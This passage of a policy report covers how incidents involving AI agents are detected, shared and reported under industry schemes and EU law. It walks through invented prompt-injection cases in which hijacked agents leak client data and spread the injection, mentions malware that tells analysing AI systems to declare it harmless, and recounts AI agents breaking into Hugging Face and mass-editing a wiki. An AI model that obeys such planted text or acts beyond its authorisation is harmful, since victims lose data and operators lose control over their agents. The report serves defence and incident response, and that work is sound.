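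The most durable of these is what a compromised agent does. A's agent read a message from outside, opened the customer list, sent it to an unfamiliar address, and copied part of the incoming message into an outgoing one. An operator can search for that copying without knowing the exploit's wording by comparing what its agent received with what it sent, though this would raise false alarms because ordinary replies often quote the original email. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped the behaviour in attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. *AgentShield* (2026) describes traps, such as fake tools and planted passwords, that an uncompromised agent has no reason to use. An agent that uses one has probably been compromised, whatever language the attacker wrote in.

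Source addresses are easy to share and check, but they can mislead. In ordinary threat reports, a bad address usually belongs to the attacker or a machine the attacker controls, but in a spreading exploit the sender is often another victim. Listing that victim's email address would damage its business, and the listing would be out of date as soon as the victim cleaned up. It is better to list the address to which the agent sent the stolen data.

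If an exploit depends on a bug in a particular connector or program, an operator can use the product versions in the report to check within minutes whether it is exposed. Versions are less useful when the weakness is in a hosted model that changes without notice.

A reusable test would answer C's question most directly. The response team could replace the harmful part of the exploit with a harmless request, such as adding a marker to a file, and C could run the test on its own agent several times. McHugh recommends recording a range of success rates instead of a single pass or fail. Existing test suites can't replace this one. Kumar and colleagues checked a suite of 1,054 cases and found that it covered only three of the twelve places where agents in their records were attacked or went wrong. But anyone who receives a tailor-made test can put the harmful part back, so the team couldn't send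 it to everyone.

### Machine-readable formats

Large security teams receive more reports than they can read, so they exchange many of them in a format called STIX. A STIX record consists of linked objects, which might describe an attack technique, a suspicious web address and the recommended response. A companion protocol, TAXII, carries the records between organisations. MITRE based its incident-sharing scheme on STIX and also publishes ATLAS in it.

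STIX has well-established ways to describe files, addresses and software, but not an agent's memory or a chain of delegation. McHugh wants his labels to go into STIX and lists the necessary extension as future work. The FLARE-AI form produces reports in another format, JSON-LD. Until the registries agree on the new fields, someone will have to translate reports between the two formats.

Language models could do some of the translation, with supervision. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested three models, which extracted only 25 to 31 percent of the 1,472 labelled indicators in a set of threat reports. They also named attack techniques that the evidence didn't support. Simple search rules produced far more false alarms, and the looser of two sets flagged about 15,000 items that weren't indicators. A model could prepare a draft for an analyst to check, but an unchecked draft would leave out most of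 what members should look for.

### One exploit, three documents

In an invented case, a travel agency's scheduling agent accepts a calendar invitation from a hotel it often works with. The invitation's description contains a hidden instruction. The agent uploads next week's client itineraries to an outside web address and copies the description into invitations to eleven other firms. A client calls about a strange invitation, and the office manager turns the agent off and contacts a response team.

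The team writes three documents and gives them Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels, which limit how far recipients may share them. FIRST maintains the protocol. TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only, and TLP:AMBER+STRICT is for their organisation. TLP:AMBER also allows sharing with clients who need to know. TLP:GREEN covers a wider community but not the public, and TLP:CLEAR has no limit. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), for example, is marked TLP:CLEAR.

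| | Confidential report | Members' alert | Public entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | TLP:AMBER | TLP:CLEAR |
| Victim | Name and contact details | "A services firm" | Removed |
| Exploit text | Complete, in a separate attachment | Removed | Removed |
| Logs | The relevant sessions, without passwords or client names | Removed | Removed |
| Product | Model, agent software and calendar connector, with versions and settings | Same, without the agency's own settings | Affected product, and the fixed version once there is one |
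| Behaviour | Every step, with times | The pattern to search for | One-sentence description |
| Addresses | The hotel, the eleven recipients and the upload address | Upload address only | Removed |
| Test | Harmless version, for the developer | On request, after a check of who is asking | Removed |
| Advice | What the agency did and whether it worked | Stop the agent from reading outside invitations, and search its logs | Same, in plain language |

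The team calls the hotel and the eleven recipients before it sends the alert, because they may be victims and haven't agreed to have their names shared. The team also asks the agency for permission to send the exploit text to the developer, which the report's label wouldn't otherwise allow. TLP:RED would have been too strict, since the analyst on the next shift couldn't have read the report.

The alert says "a services firm" because few travel agencies may use that calendar connector, and members could guess which one it was. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that rare combinations of details can identify a victim. They favour broad categories over narrative, with each category large enough that a victim can't be singled out. The team can't follow that advice fully, because members need the exact product version to check their exposure. It therefore includes the version but describes the industry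 only in broad terms.

TLP:AMBER suits the alert because many members run agents for customers and have to warn them. A firm like C that belongs to no sharing body gets only the public entry, so that entry has to contain enough information to act on. In STIX, the team can label each object and have software produce the shorter versions. This is faster than editing three documents and less likely to leave a client's name in the wrong one.

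The labels depend on trust because they don't encrypt the alert, and a member that forwards it to the wrong person can't get it back. The team should also say whether members may paste the alert into a hosted AI model, since that sends it to another company.

### Attacks on the registry

A registry that collects this material would be an attractive target for attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to document, among other things, the authentication tokens an agent used, which may still open the victim's accounts. A report can usually identify a token without including it, and the victim should replace the token anyway. Pustozerova and colleagues also describe an attacker who breaks into a firm that has a duty to report, solely to get its confidential information into the report. If a compromised agent helps write the report, it could hide stolen data in the text, and the firm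 would send that data out when it files the report.

Attackers can also read entries to find flaws nobody has fixed. FLARE-AI limits this danger by not storing reports centrally, but a service that keeps no reports can't match B's email to the one C submits a week later. A registry of spreading exploits therefore has to keep some record of each report, though it could store the exploit texts separately from the descriptions it uses for matching. It also has to vet its members. If members gain access by submitting a report, as in MITRE's scheme, an attacker may be able to get in with one plausible, made-up incident.

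Publishing only totals doesn't fully protect the victims either. If a registry publishes the number of incidents involving a product once five firms have reported one, a competitor could file four invented reports. If a number then appears, the competitor learns that at least one other firm has reported an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues warn of this kind of attack, which identity binding would make harder.

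False reports could do more immediate damage if members' software acts on alerts automatically. One invented report might get a hotel's email blocked across an industry. A subtler attacker could report a very common phrase as a sign of infection, which would set off everyone's filters and lead people to ignore them. Even honest reporters may pass on false evidence, because a compromised agent can alter its own logs. Reporters should therefore state on the form whether the agent could write to the attached logs.

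A report of a prompt injection usually includes the injection's text, so an agent that sorts incoming reports will read it and could follow it. Attackers have already tried something similar. McHugh describes a malware sample from June 2025 that contained an instruction for any AI system analysing it to declare it harmless. The instruction failed on the models that researchers tested, but a registry would receive such texts every day, from attackers who can keep trying.

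The model that reads the attachments should therefore have no tools and no access to other reports, and its output should be limited to fixed categories. A person can then decide what to send out. The outgoing alerts need similar care, because many members will have agents read them, and an exploit that got into the feed would reach every member at once. Product names, version numbers and fixed categories leave much less room for an instruction than free-text advice does, but the advice is the part that the staff of a small haulage firm are most likely to understand.

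## Which bodies for sharing AI incidents have been proposed or built since 2024?

A registry can store incident reports, but warning other firms requires an organisation that knows whom to contact. MITRE's sharing scheme might become one. Since 2024, groups of companies and several parts of the US government have announced others, some of which exist mainly as drafts or press releases.

### The Frontier Model Forum

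The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by large AI developers. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, they all signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models (such as jailbreaks and other inputs that get past safeguards), threats (such as who is trying to break into a model and how) and dangerous capabilities (such as help with biological weapons or skill at hacking). Sharing is voluntary, and only members receive the information.

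The text that compromised the freight broker's agent would probably count as a flaw of this kind. But the Forum describes the agreement as narrow and aimed at major risks to national security and public safety, so a stolen customer list seems unlikely to qualify. An exploit that could spread through thousands of companies would be more likely to qualify, if a member recognised it from the first few reports.

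The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve their models, but it gives no numbers or examples. Longpre and colleagues found that developers seem to share little with competitors, but at least six developers now have a private channel for sharing with each other.

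The incidents of July 2026 suggest that this channel has limits. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been in the agreement for over a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet Anthropic searched its own test records only after OpenAI's public post. If OpenAI shared anything privately before then, it didn't prompt a search.

The agreement may not have been meant for this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats the three activities in its title as separate. Information sharing pools knowledge about risks among developers, or between developers and government. In incident reporting, as the Forum defines it, a company informs an authority within a set time after the event, and the information typically flows one way. Incident response happens in real time, among the company's own teams and the affected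 parties. The Forum provides only information sharing. A CERT connects all three activities, and the freight case needs that connection because C has to be warned within an hour of B's report.

The Frontier Model Forum also planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. Its *FMF Information Sharing* lists no result from this, and the latest entry is from May 2026. Even a successful trial would have left out Hugging Face, the German wiki and every operator in the freight case.

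### Two launches at Kennedy Space Center

Operators can join the private AI-ISAC, headquartered at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Its host is an association of information sharing and analysis organisations (ISAOs), which resemble ISACs but needn't represent a single industry. AI-ISAC (2023) announced its inauguration in a press release that December. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced it again in much the same words, but with a different executive director.

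Its membership rules would suit A, B and C, since private companies, government agencies, universities and owners of critical infrastructure can all join. The 2023 press release even quotes a director at DHL's freight business. Members are supposed to get threat intelligence, tools and help coordinating a response, around the clock. But neither press release gives the number of members, names an AI developer among them, describes an alert that the center has sent, or mentions AI agents. Press releases leave things out, but after nearly two years the second one could have included some evidence of activity.

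### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the only one of these proposals that deals specifically with incidents involving agents. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia assembled and launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The alliance began with a few dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, when it published the SAFE draft for comment. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, is hosting the discussion.

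According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report any incident in which an AI system gets into or exploits someone else's system without permission, or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report certain near misses, and any system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. Members would have to report these incidents regardless of intent or any belief that the target was only a simulation. That rule would have covered Anthropic's incidents, in which the test environment was supposed to have no connection to the internet.

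Joining would be optional, but members would have to meet these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

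The 30-day deadline is the least binding. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft's exception for "security, legal and investigative constraints", which could cover almost any incident that a company would rather not publish.

Members would also preserve evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions, credentials and the agent's step-by-step trace. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the approach is modeled on NASA's reporting system for aviation, with the harness as the flight recorder. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, so it can record everything the agent does. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes an Uber system that already covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day and reconstructs the chain of causes behind an agent's actions. That system is now among the alliance's shared tools.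 A freight broker is unlikely to have anything comparable unless its software supplier provides it.

### What SAFE would have changed

Anthropic's response in July would have nearly met these deadlines. It notified the affected organisations on the next working day and published its account three days later, when a confidential report to SAFE would have been due. The draft would have added little in that case, though it might have given other developers the details in a form they could use.

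The German wiki is harder to classify. If the incident was reportable under SAFE, OpenAI would have had to tell the wiki's host as soon as possible. But the wiki was open for anyone to edit, so OpenAI could have argued that its agents hadn't entered anything without authorisation. The final text should specify whether cases like this are reportable, since agents will encounter many websites that are open to everyone but not meant for 15,000 automated edits.

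SAFE had been open for comment for a month when OpenAI argued that the industry lacked a disclosure standard. SAFE was still a draft rather than a standard, but OpenAI could have followed the draft's deadlines without joining anything.

In the freight case, SAFE would create a duty that none of the three firms has now. Once A realised that its agent had sent out the customer list, it would have to tell everyone affected, which should include B and C because the agent had tried to exploit their systems. C would then get a warning directly, without waiting for anyone to analyse the exploit. But this depends on A noticing the leak, and it hasn't. B has only a blocked email, which may or may not be among the near misses that count.

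SAFE would also be slow to warn firms not yet hit by the exploit. According to the Linux Foundation, it would look for controls that fail repeatedly and could then publish tests, detection rules and machine-readable policies. These would be valuable, but producing them requires studying many incidents. Neither the foundation nor the press accounts mention a quick alert to all members after a single report.

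The Open Secure AI Alliance might do more to combine firms' findings about a campaign like the one on ClawHub. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists OpenClaw and Snyk, one of the firms that examined the marketplace, among the inaugural partners. But most of the malicious skills tricked people into installing a program that stole data, and the agent may not have broken into anything. So, based on Axios's description of the reportable events, members might not have had to report the campaign.

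### Who has joined, and what became of the draft

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members when the alliance launched or when it published the draft, and none of them appears to have joined since. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, couldn't establish why. The alliance also campaigns for open models, while the US government has been considering whether to restrict some of them, and companies that sell access to closed models may not want to support that campaign. This can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft is a member of both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum. The three companies don't avoid industry groups in general, since all of them helped to launch the Coalition for Secure AI, which aims to make AI applications more secure (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium*, 2024).

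Their absence matters for this kind of exchange because two of them caused the incidents that prompted the draft, and all three can see traffic from many operators at once. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software firm Exabeam, told Muncaster that the main developers "need to be at the table". He also wants agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its limits. John Strand, who owns another security firm, suspects that many such initiatives aim to set standards before governments do.

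The draft also doesn't specify who would keep the reports, though it recommends that SAFE operate neutrally, with no single vendor in control. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that in aviation, NASA holds the data instead of the regulator, whereas SAFE has no independent custodian and no safe harbour. Several of the companies behind the draft sell security products, and a rival might hesitate to give them its agents' logs. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but he was speaking one week after the alliance formed, mostly about companies that had chosen to join.

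In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as the current request for comments. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and no exchange is known to be receiving reports.

### Washington's plans

The US government's first attempt was a playbook from its cybersecurity agency. CISA (2025) published it that January for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and foreign governments. The playbook explains how partners can share incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, what protections apply and what CISA does with the information. It recommends the Traffic Light Protocol labels used in the travel agency example. Participation is voluntary, according to Dark Reading's *CISA's AI Playbook Pushes for More Information Sharing*. A 2015 law provides some of the legal protection,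 but only for information that qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure, according to Alston & Bird's *CISA Releases the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*.

The playbook comes closest to a CERT of all the arrangements in this section, since CISA already receives reports, checks them and issues public warnings. But the Brennan Center reports that the Trump administration has since cut the agency's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed a further budget cut of $700 million. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source says that companies now find it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. That uncertainty would make the playbook less useful, because it tells partners to contact CISA.

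The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which the Department of Homeland Security would set up with the Commerce Department's AI center and the White House cyber director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, because officials see AI security as a problem for every sector. It would have the same name as the private center in Florida, which could confuse people about which one to contact.

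In February 2026 the government's AI-ISAC was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to CISA's Nick Andersen in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He had no launch date. Officials were trying to avoid duplicating what companies already had and to balance government and industry leadership. They also wanted to design it well enough that industry wouldn't feel a need to create "a separate, parallel group" later. Six months later, the alliance published SAFE, an industry proposal for such a group. The AI-ISAC doesn't appear to have opened by December, more than 16 months after the plan called for it.

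The White House set up a narrower group. An executive order in June 2026 told the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the national cyber director's office to bring AI developers together with providers of essential services. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the resulting group shares software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems have found, so that members don't duplicate work. It includes developers of open models, although officials didn't name them. The group could handle something like the PHP flaws of October 2026, but it isn't designed for attacks on agents, and a haulage firm would qualify as an essential service only if officials interpreted the term broadly.

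On 4 October, President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society. National intelligence director Jay Clayton leads it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). CISA has no visible role in it, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). An intelligence agency may know more than CISA about foreign attackers, but it has less practice in telling ordinary businesses what to do.

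### A channel to China

Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, after a summit in September, the US announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. It isn't clear which incidents the channel covers, or whether either government would tell companies what it learned.

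Such a channel could be useful in an outbreak, because many operators outside China run Chinese models on their own machines. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the July break-in, and some of the models that picked up ideas from other agents in the mind-virus study were also Chinese. No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. If an exploit worked only on a Chinese model, an American response team might need the developer's help and have no established way to ask for it. But reaching an engineer through two governments would be slow, and developers could more easily exchange their security teams' contact details.

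### The bodies compared

| Body | Who can take part | What they share | Compulsory? | Covers agents? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large developers | Model flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | No | In part | In use since 2025 |
| Private AI-ISAC | Companies, agencies, universities | Threat intelligence | No | Not mentioned | Launched, activity unclear |
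| SAFE | Developers, operators, researchers and others | Incidents and near misses | For those who join | Yes | Draft |
| CISA playbook | CISA's partners | Incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems | No | Not singled out | Published, but CISA has lost a third of its staff |
| Government AI-ISAC | Not decided | Threat intelligence | Not decided | Not decided | No known launch |
| July 2026 coordination group | AI developers and essential services | Software flaws that AI has found | Not stated | No | Launched |
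| Super Intelligence Force | Federal government | Coordination, no announced reporting channel | – | Not stated | Announced in October |
| US–China channel | Two governments | AI incidents | Not stated | Not stated | Announced in September |

### How much experts want this

In July 2026, researchers from the policy institute RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations published *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which ranks what the AI security field should do first. They interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop to refine the results. More than 20 people contributed. They scored possible projects for importance and for cost-effectiveness, meaning the security gained for the effort and money spent.

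Sharing information and incidents ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, but sixth for cost-effectiveness. A website that collects trusted security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, and incident response playbooks ranked third. The difference is plausible because a few people can write a playbook in several months, while an exchange needs staff, legal agreements and members who trust each other before it produces anything.

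Gekker and colleagues propose a system for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons between AI developers, other industries and government. It would cover both attacks on AI and attacks that use AI. They also want the government to share classified intelligence with developers, and they want companies and agencies to plan their response to incidents together. None of the existing bodies does all this. The Frontier Model Forum handles threats and flaws for six companies, and SAFE would handle incident reports and lessons. Sharing classified intelligence would favour large developers that can employ people with security clearances, so it would do little for most operators.

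The paper discloses substantial conflicts of interest. Irregular sells testing and auditing to AI developers, and two of its co-founders, who own shares in it, co-wrote the paper. The company helped design the interviews and the workshop, and could profit if developers followed several of the recommendations. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND gave independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether the method favoured those interests.

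These conflicts bear more on other parts of the ranking than on information sharing. Standards for expert security testing came second for cost-effectiveness, and Irregular offers such testing. An incident exchange could even cause Irregular trouble, since it was Anthropic's partner in the tests behind the July incidents. The small number of participants is a bigger reason for caution, because with about 20 people, a few different guests could have changed the order. The participants were also mostly leaders of large organisations, who may think of an exchange as something between developers and government. The owner of a haulage firm might have ranked having someone to phone above a deterrence strategy.

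### A new body or the old ones?

Soon after the Action Plan came out, IT-ISAC, an existing center for technology companies, objected to founding AI-ISAC. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or custom malware. ISACs look at all the threats their members face, so they can advise which ones deserve attention first. IT-ISAC already had forums for AI threats, and the ISACs share information through a national council. If the government had intelligence about AI attacks, nothing prevented it from sharing it immediately.

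Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, made a similar case to a House subcommittee that June (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He said that adding information about advanced models and agents to existing channels would be faster than building new institutions. He also asked for clear guidance on what competitors can share without breaking antitrust or export control law. Both organisations have an interest in opposing a new center, since it could compete with them for members and attention. But trust takes time to build, and the slow progress of the government's AI-ISAC supports Meserole's point about speed.

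IT-ISAC's comparison works well for attackers who use AI to write phishing emails, which a bank or a hospital can treat much like any other phishing, but less well when the agent is the target. Investigating the text that B blocked means running it on several models, in the kind of agent software that A and C use, and asking developers about changes that outsiders can't see. An ISAC for hauliers would have little reason to employ people who can do that. The exploit could also move from freight to hotels to banks within a day, and each industry's center might not realise the others had the same exploit, as happened with the WANK worm.

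But a new body for AI alone would have trouble reaching those hotels and banks. Their staff may already read alerts from their own industry's center, and the new body would have to persuade them to read its alerts too. The sensible division is for a small technical team to test exploits and write warnings, and for existing ISACs and national CERTs to distribute them. The first CERT worked somewhat like this, with a small staff, many outside specialists and separate teams for other networks.

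Somebody has to connect the existing channels, since each new exchange could add another form to fill in. Organisations also follow different rules about what they can pass on, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The Frontier Model Forum has promised to work on making these channels compatible, which may be more urgent than founding another. Longpre and others proposed a coordinating centre for flaw reports, which Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) also recommends. The centre could also take in operators' incidents and pass them to the right exchange.

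### Firms that belong to nothing

Suppose C has 30 employees, no security staff and an agent that came with its scheduling software. It could join SAFE, if SAFE opens, but would then have to preserve traces, notify customers within 72 hours and perhaps publish a report. These duties make sense for Nvidia but would discourage C from joining, and C may never have heard of the alliance anyway. To attract small members, an exchange would need a lighter form of membership, in which a firm receives warnings and promises only to report what it notices.

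C is more likely to get protection through its suppliers, which can reach far more small firms than a membership drive would. The alliance's partners include Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and Workday, whose software many businesses already use. If one of them received a detection rule from SAFE, it could build the rule into its product, and C wouldn't have to read anything. A developer in the Frontier Model Forum could also block an exploit on its own servers for all its customers.

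However, they reach only customers of suppliers linked to the alliance. If C's scheduling software comes from a small company outside the alliance and runs on a model from OpenAI, SAFE has no direct link to either supplier. If C uses OpenClaw on its own computer, the project's maintainers could hear about the exploit through the alliance, but would still have to tell everyone who had installed the program.

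A silent block also leaves C unaware of what happened before it. If C's agent accepted the malicious passage on Monday and the developer blocked it on Tuesday, the agent may already have sent messages to C's own customers. The supplier has C's email address, so it should tell C to check, and the exchange should make such notices a condition of membership. Firms that no supplier can reach would need a public warning from a body they have heard of. CISA is the obvious candidate in the United States, so its absence from the newer groups is a practical problem. After the 1988 worm, researchers asked for an emergency broadcast network, but none of the new bodies has announced anything like it.

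B has something to report but may not know where to send it. B's staff would probably call whoever sold them the agent, so a supplier that belongs to an exchange should have to accept these calls and forward them, whether or not its own product is at fault.

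## What must be reported by law, and does the report reach other operators?

A law can require reports from everyone it covers, including firms that haven't joined an exchange and so aren't bound by its conditions. The EU and the US each have laws that require, or will soon require, reports about AI or cyberattacks. Legislators wrote most of these laws before exploits that spread between agents were a concern, and we need a concrete case to see which would apply.

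### An outbreak at forty firms

Suppose a prompt injection gets into the email assistants of 40 firms in the EU and the US, including a large American hospital group. Thirty of the firms use an assistant that a Dublin software company installs on their computers. The other ten use a rival's assistant, which runs entirely in a web browser. Both products rely on a model from a large American developer.

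The outbreak starts at nine on Monday morning. Infected assistants copy some emails to an outside address and pass the injection on. The Dublin company learns of the outbreak at three that afternoon. The two assistant makers stop it by Wednesday morning, and nobody is injured.

### Article 73 of the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (roughly, the company that makes it or sells it under its own name) to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people for loans, or serve as safety parts of certain products.

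The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, it must report as soon as it has established a likely link between the system and the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or for certain breaches of EU law that affect people in several countries. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model reports instead to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

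The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must notify the Commission immediately. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to warn other providers or operators. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls the duty "an early warning system", but the warning would go to regulators.

One provision could slow down a repair. A provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes, and the draft guidance counts software updates as such alterations. The provider doesn't need permission, but engineers responding to an outbreak would have to remember to send the notice before making such a change.

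The duty currently applies to almost no systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 isn't on the list of postponed provisions, and Pustozerova and colleagues give its start date as 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus exempts systems put on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities. A recruitment agent on sale today is therefore outside the duty unless its maker significantly changes its design after 2 December 2027. Agents change so often that few makers would keep this exemption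 for long.

The forty firms' assistants handle ordinary email, which isn't a high-risk use, so nobody would owe an Article 73 report even after 2027.

### Does a compromise count, or only harm?

Pustozerova and colleagues argue that harm triggers Article 73 and that compromise does not, so the agent flaws they list fall outside it unless they cause such harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* has the definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four things:

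- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The claim holds so far, because an attacker who takes over an agent and does nothing further has caused none of these. A near miss like firm B's blocked email doesn't count either, and the draft guidance confirms that the Act doesn't require reporting of plain "incidents".

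The item on fundamental rights is harder to apply. It describes a breach of law rather than an injury, and the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. If the injection had hit recruitment agents after 2027 and copied a hundred thousand job applications, the wording alone might well require the provider to report it, even if no applicant suffered a loss. But the draft guidance would limit reports to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, and its examples all involve discrimination, such as a credit system that excludes people with certain names. A leak also isn't automatically an infringement, since a company can meet its security obligations and still lose data.

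An attacker's involvement doesn't seem to rule out a report. The draft guidance limits the duty to systems in their intended use or in reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include behaviour that results from interaction with other AI systems. That seems to cover a message from an infected agent. Pustozerova and colleagues are right that a compromise alone is not enough, but a large enough theft of personal data might be reportable without any injury or damage. The theft of some emails from 40 firms would probably be too small.

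### The makers of the largest models

*Article 55* of the same Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable models) to report relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, and the Omnibus delay for high-risk systems doesn't affect it.

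The deadlines are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Pustozerova and colleagues consider its Commitment 9 the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. The Code gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and theft of the model. Signatories must therefore report some compromises before they cause any of the four harms in the Act.

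Whether the forty-firm outbreak is a "serious cybersecurity breach" is debatable. The developer could argue that nobody broke into its model, which merely followed instructions in an email, but the attack worked only because the model followed them. If the developer accepted that the outbreak qualified and had heard about it on Tuesday, its report would be due on Sunday, four days after the outbreak ended. Some developers may hesitate to report because doing so could look like admitting fault, but the Commission's reporting form makes clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

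Article 55 does not require the AI Office to pass a warning on. In the German wiki case, for example, the Commission had an incident report about OpenAI's agents, probably filed under the article's reporting duty, before the wiki's host had heard anything from OpenAI.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026 and also covers products that were already on the market.

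Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), manufacturers must report two things, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first is a vulnerability, if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security, including one that only could have damaged the product's ability to protect data or functions. A compromise clearly counts under this law. The CRA also defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover prompt injection even if security engineers call it something else.

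The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the early warning only has to indicate that the manufacturer is dealing with a reportable event and name the countries where the product is available.

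In the forty-firm case, the Dublin company's early warning would be due by three o'clock on Tuesday, while the outbreak was still going on. None of the other AI or cybersecurity reports would be due that early. The company would file the warning on a single online platform, which would send it to Ireland's national response team and ENISA at the same time. The Irish team would then have to share it without delay with the teams in every other EU country where the product is available, as the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page confirms. The company must also inform affected users itself, so this is one of the few laws under which a report leads directly to a warning for operators.

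Reports could still be delayed or false. The receiving team can delay sharing in exceptional cases, at the manufacturer's request or on its own initiative, and a manufacturer that claims such a case in its 72-hour notification can keep the full details from ENISA for a while. A manufacturer might want to hold back a spreading exploit that has no complete fix, which is where holding back would do the most damage. The platform also does not yet connect automatically to companies' own systems, so someone has to fill in the form by hand. To get reports in quickly, ENISA lets a representative file up to 20 notifications before the national team has verified who they work for, which is sensible in an emergency but leaves room for some invented reports.

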